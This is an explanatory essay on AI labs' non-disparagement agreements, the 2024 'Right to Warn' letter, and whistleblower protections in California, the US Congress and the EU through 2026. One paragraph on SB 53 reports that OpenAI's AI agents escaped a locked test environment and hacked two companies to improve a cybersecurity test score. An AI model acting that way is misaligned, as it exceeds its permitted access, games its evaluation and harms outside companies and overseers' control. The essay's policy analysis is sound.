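On 23 May OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", Quartz reported. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" that it was only now changing the language.

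A week later it was still unclear how many people were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. One reason, according to a former employee, was that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so this person had asked the company for permission before saying anything.

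Piper replied under the post that the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. Those who had signed earlier sometimes had to ask. Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, because most people have little reason to announce a change in their legal position. The legal effect was less certain, because in some emails OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change.

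Piper said Sutskever was one of the exceptions who had a mutual agreement. She thought the former OpenAI leaders who founded Anthropic probably did too.

### Anthropic's agreements

In the summer of 2024 Anthropic faced a similar accusation. A LessWrong user called habryka wrote, based on private information, that the company had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep its existence secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied on the forum, and *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* preserves the exchange. He said that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June.

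He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. habryka called this a lie, because the wording had been explicit. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement clearly forbade him to discuss it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. The company later released Nanda from his entire agreement, not only for safety matters.

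The accusation was therefore correct about secrecy, but Anthropic's conduct was milder than OpenAI's because people who refused to sign risked losing severance pay, not equity they already owned. One employee who left in June 2023 reported receiving no such offer. Still, an outsider could not have known that Nanda had promised not to criticise Anthropic.

### What silence can show

When a company can buy silence and keep the purchase secret, a former employee's silence is not evidence of contentment. In a hypothetical example, 100 people leave a lab, and 40 of them have serious criticisms. If everyone is free to talk, perhaps 30 of the critics speak up. Only 10 of the 70 who stay silent are then critics, or about 14%, so silence is a fairly good sign that someone has no serious criticisms. If the lab's contracts silence all but one of the critics, 39 of the 99 silent people are critics. That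 is about 39%, almost the same as the 40% among everyone who left, so silence has lost nearly all its value as evidence.

In mid-May 2024, reporters covering OpenAI could not tell whether William Saunders's "no comment" about why he quit came from a contract, a wish for privacy or a lack of anything to say. Sutskever's farewell is slightly more informative because he praised the company's prospects, which a ban on criticism would not have required, but he could still have had complaints.

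*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy in which former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI would say so publicly. Each such statement would make the silence of the others slightly stronger evidence that they are not free to do so. The post focused especially on former OpenAI staff who now evaluate AI models or advise governments, since the public relies on their judgement of the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed a non-disparagement agreement, replied that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, but he agreed that the secrecy was wrong. Another commenter wanted clear evidence that an agreement had affected someone's decisions or statements before calling it a serious breach of trust. Such evidence is hard to obtain because the agreements keep criticism from being published.

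### The case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A departing researcher may know how to train a more capable model, where a system's security is weak, or what customers have told the company privately. Publishing such details could help a competitor or an attacker, and some of the people who worry most about AI want labs to guard their technical methods more closely. A non-disclosure agreement already protects this information. Adding a non-disparagement agreement stops people from criticising the company even when they use only public information.

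Employers have an argument for the second kind of contract. Someone they have fired may give a one-sided account, which the employer may be unable to answer without exposing private facts about other staff. This could justify paying a person not to discuss their own dismissal, provided they are free to mention the agreement. It does not justify a lifelong ban on criticising the company's later decisions, and defamation law already gives employers a remedy for damaging falsehoods.

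The June open letter asked labs to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risk. Even if labs do, ordinary confidentiality agreements remain a larger obstacle, as the former employee who went to METR pointed out. They forbid insiders to reveal what they saw at work, which is usually the basis for their most useful criticism.

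## The right to warn and the limits of whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI promised to release former staff from its non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

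The former employees who signed included Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Saunders had declined to say why he quit, but his signature suggests that he had criticisms at the time. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

### The argument and the four demands

The signatories began from the claim that advanced AI carries serious risks, from misinformation and deeper inequality to human extinction. Their argument for a right to warn had four premises:

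1. Labs know things that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else.
2. Labs have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this.
3. As long as governments do not oversee the labs effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
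4. Confidentiality agreements, weak legal protection and fear of retaliation keep these employees from speaking.

Labs clearly know more than the public. The public learned of the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power, for example, only because insiders talked. OpenAI's history also supports the doubt about corporate governance, since its nonprofit board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not stop him from returning within a week. The claim about employees holds only while outside oversight is weak. Even a well-staffed regulator, though, would want insiders' help to know where to look.

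The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles, each of which would require changes in how a company treats its staff:

1. Labs should not forbid or punish criticism about risk. A company would have to drop non-disparagement clauses that cover such criticism, stop enforcing old ones, and never touch a critic's vested equity.
2. Labs should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns. A company would have to build a channel from current and former staff to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, and let users check that nobody can identify them.
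3. Labs should support open criticism. A company would have to let staff discuss risks with the public, provided they protect trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements could still cover training methods, but not, for example, a skipped safety test.
4. Labs should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. A company would have to give up firing or suing them. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, but wanted them free to go to the public until one existed.

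OpenAI had already promised most of what they wanted on non-disparagement. Asking for protection for people who publish confidential information was far more ambitious, because companies routinely rely on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to keep their secrets.

### What the law protected in 2024

People use the word "whistleblowing" for much more than the law protects. A statute sets conditions on who makes the disclosure, what it is about, who receives it and how strong the person's grounds are. Someone who doesn't meet one of these conditions can lose protection, however important the information is.

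California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law, and they must report it to a public body, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The law does not cover reports to journalists, or contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. In 2024 few laws governed how labs tested or guarded models, so an employee worried about a model often had no violation to report.

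Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law had the same gap. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers industry by industry, usually after a disaster, as it did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Federal employees have broader protection, because they can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

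Courts can work with the danger standard, since the federal government has used it for its own staff for decades. Lawmakers do have a reason to tie protection to illegality instead, because a court can compare an employee's report with a statute, whereas there is no agreed standard for how dangerous a model may be.

### Three kinds of warning

How much a right to warn would add depends on what the employee wants to report.

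In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They said the agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relied on a Washington Post report. They could use ordinary whistleblower law because they had a specific violation to allege and a regulator to receive it, so a right to warn would have added little. Because the complaint was about contracts, it did not test whether the SEC would act on a dangerous model. The SEC does not appear to have announced an outcome, so the allegation remains unproven.

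OpenAI broke a voluntary promise when it failed to deliver the 20% of computing power, but this was probably not illegal, so Californian law would not have protected an employee who disclosed the figures. This is the best case for a right to warn, because the information is specific, other people can check it, and it does not help anyone build a dangerous model. OpenAI could still argue that the figures fall under the signatories' exception for trade secrets, since they would show competitors where it was investing.

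Researchers usually need no confidential information to forecast a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon made his forecast without revealing anything about Anthropic's models. Researchers who make such forecasts mainly need to be able to speak without losing their jobs or equity. A right to warn would allow that, but it would not make their forecasts more reliable, and a regulator who received such a forecast would have nothing to inspect.

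### Objections to the letter

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, criticized the signatories for offering few details. It said Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article about the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The Platformer article added that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or explain what safe development would look like.

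Platformer also suggested a reply, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is plausible, but a signatory with nothing to reveal could give the same excuse. A better reply is that the demands don't depend on a hidden danger. Vox had already shown that OpenAI threatened people's equity to prevent criticism, and that was reason enough to ask labs to stop. The lack of detail does weaken the letter as evidence for Kokotajlo's separate charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI.

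Another objection is that disclosures can expose trade secrets or dangerous knowledge. An employee who wants to show that a model can help design a weapon might publish the dangerous instructions themselves. The signatories partly answered this by excluding trade secrets from open criticism and by accepting that staff should try other channels first. They did not say who decides whether those channels have failed, and an employee who loses an argument about safety may think the process failed when managers think it worked. Reporting to a regulator avoids much of the danger of publication, but it helps only if the regulator has the expertise to understand the report and the power to act on it.

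OpenAI responded that it already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both were inside the company, and the signatories objected that they could voice their concerns only to companies that might be failing to address them. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for changing its non-disparagement policy but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

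Daniel Colson, who heads the AI Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group, supported the signatories. But he told TIME, in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*, that the larger problem was that nobody required the companies to carry out safety testing. Requiring these tests would also help whistleblowers, because an employee could then report a skipped test as a violation.

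### Policies and laws since 2024

By December 2026, OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns, and California and the European Union had extended their whistleblower protections to AI. Congress was still considering a federal law.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they can report | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors | Misconduct and any good-faith concern about AI safety | October 2024 version, revised 12 January 2026 |
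| California's SB 53 | Employees of companies that train the largest models | Breaches of the act; some staff can also report catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to address a serious danger | Not in force; introduced in May 2025 |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 for the AI Act |

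#### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's policy lets staff report a broad range of concerns, including gaps in testing, weak safeguards and failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. An employee could therefore report that OpenAI had broken a promise in the framework, even if no law required the company to keep it.

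The policy does not meet the demand about publishing confidential information. It treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and in the announcement OpenAI (2026) defended its ban on revealing trade secrets on national security grounds. The anonymous hotline also falls short of what the signatories wanted. OpenAI's compliance team runs it, and although OpenAI promises that it cannot see data that identifies users, the policy gives staff no way to verify this.

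When someone reports a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation. The review could catch a manager who hid a test result, but it would do little for a researcher who thinks well-informed executives are taking too much risk.

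In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The nonprofit had advised OpenAI on the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own suggestions. Outsiders also could not compare many policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI both reported having policies that they had not made public.

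#### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities has legal protection.

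The law therefore turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a large developer pledged computing power in its framework and then broke the pledge, an employee could report the breach. A pledge in a blog post, like OpenAI's in 2023, is harder to enforce. The act bans materially false statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk, but a sincere promise does not become a false statement just because the company later breaks it.

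Employees who warn about dangers that break no law have narrower protection. It covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and LawAI expects courts may have to decide who that includes. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

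An incident from July 2026 shows how high this threshold is. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who had noticed the weakness in the test environment beforehand would have been protected for warning about catastrophic risk only if they had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, not just a break-in.

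SB 53 comes closer to what the 2024 letter asked for on internal reporting. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that large developers must provide an anonymous channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and send quarterly summaries to company directors. The act also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

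The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is trivial for a business of this size. An employee's lawsuit is a greater threat, because it can lead to damages and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. That shift helps fired employees, who can rarely prove why the company fired them. But LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so an employee could report a lawful danger and keep their job without the report leading to any action.

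#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove the high threshold. People could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report weak security that might let someone steal an advanced model. An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face would have a much better chance of qualifying for protection. A specific flaw in a test environment would fit the bill's wording better than a general forecast of extinction.

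Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would let whistleblowers report to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

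Lawmakers were still fighting over other parts of the defence bill on 12 November, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law since. Congress could also weaken existing protection. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could affect SB 53.

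#### The European Union

Unlike the American measures, EU law sometimes protects people who go public. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the Whistleblowing Directive that someone can speak to the media if they have already reported a breach and the company or the authorities have not acted properly within three months. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or that the authorities would collude with the company or expose them to retaliation. They may reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

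The right to go public under the EU directive comes closer than the other laws to meeting the letter's demand on confidential information. The three-month limit also helps settle when other processes have failed. However, the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, not of every serious danger, and it may not cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. It applies to working relationships under EU law, which leaves out most staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's Californian headquarters. The right to go public also differs between member states' laws.

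The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who used it before 2 August 2026 had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet automatically protect them from retaliation.

Leike, Coxon and Robinson all made their criticism public. Little has changed since 2024 for a Californian employee who wants to make confidential information public. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, and the federal bill would protect reports to Congress, but neither covers disclosures to a newspaper such as the Guardian.

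### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group of insiders spoke up while still employed at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

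People who speak out while employed have some advantages over those who leave. They have current information, they can still influence decisions, and nobody can dismiss them as bitter former employees. Their support also weakens the objection that a departing critic must be wrong because so many colleagues stayed. More than a thousand people at competing companies agreed only that the world might need a way to slow down, but their agreement is better evidence of widespread concern than one resignation.

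But employees still depend on their company for pay and promotion, so criticising it is risky. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" largely avoided this risk because their leaders agreed with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The 2024 signatories, by contrast, had accused their employers of avoiding oversight, and the four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

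The size of the 2026 letter is therefore weak evidence of whether staff can safely criticise a lab that disagrees with them. Evan Hubinger's public remark in September of that year about Anthropic's missing plan for superintelligence is better evidence, because it made his own employer look worse.
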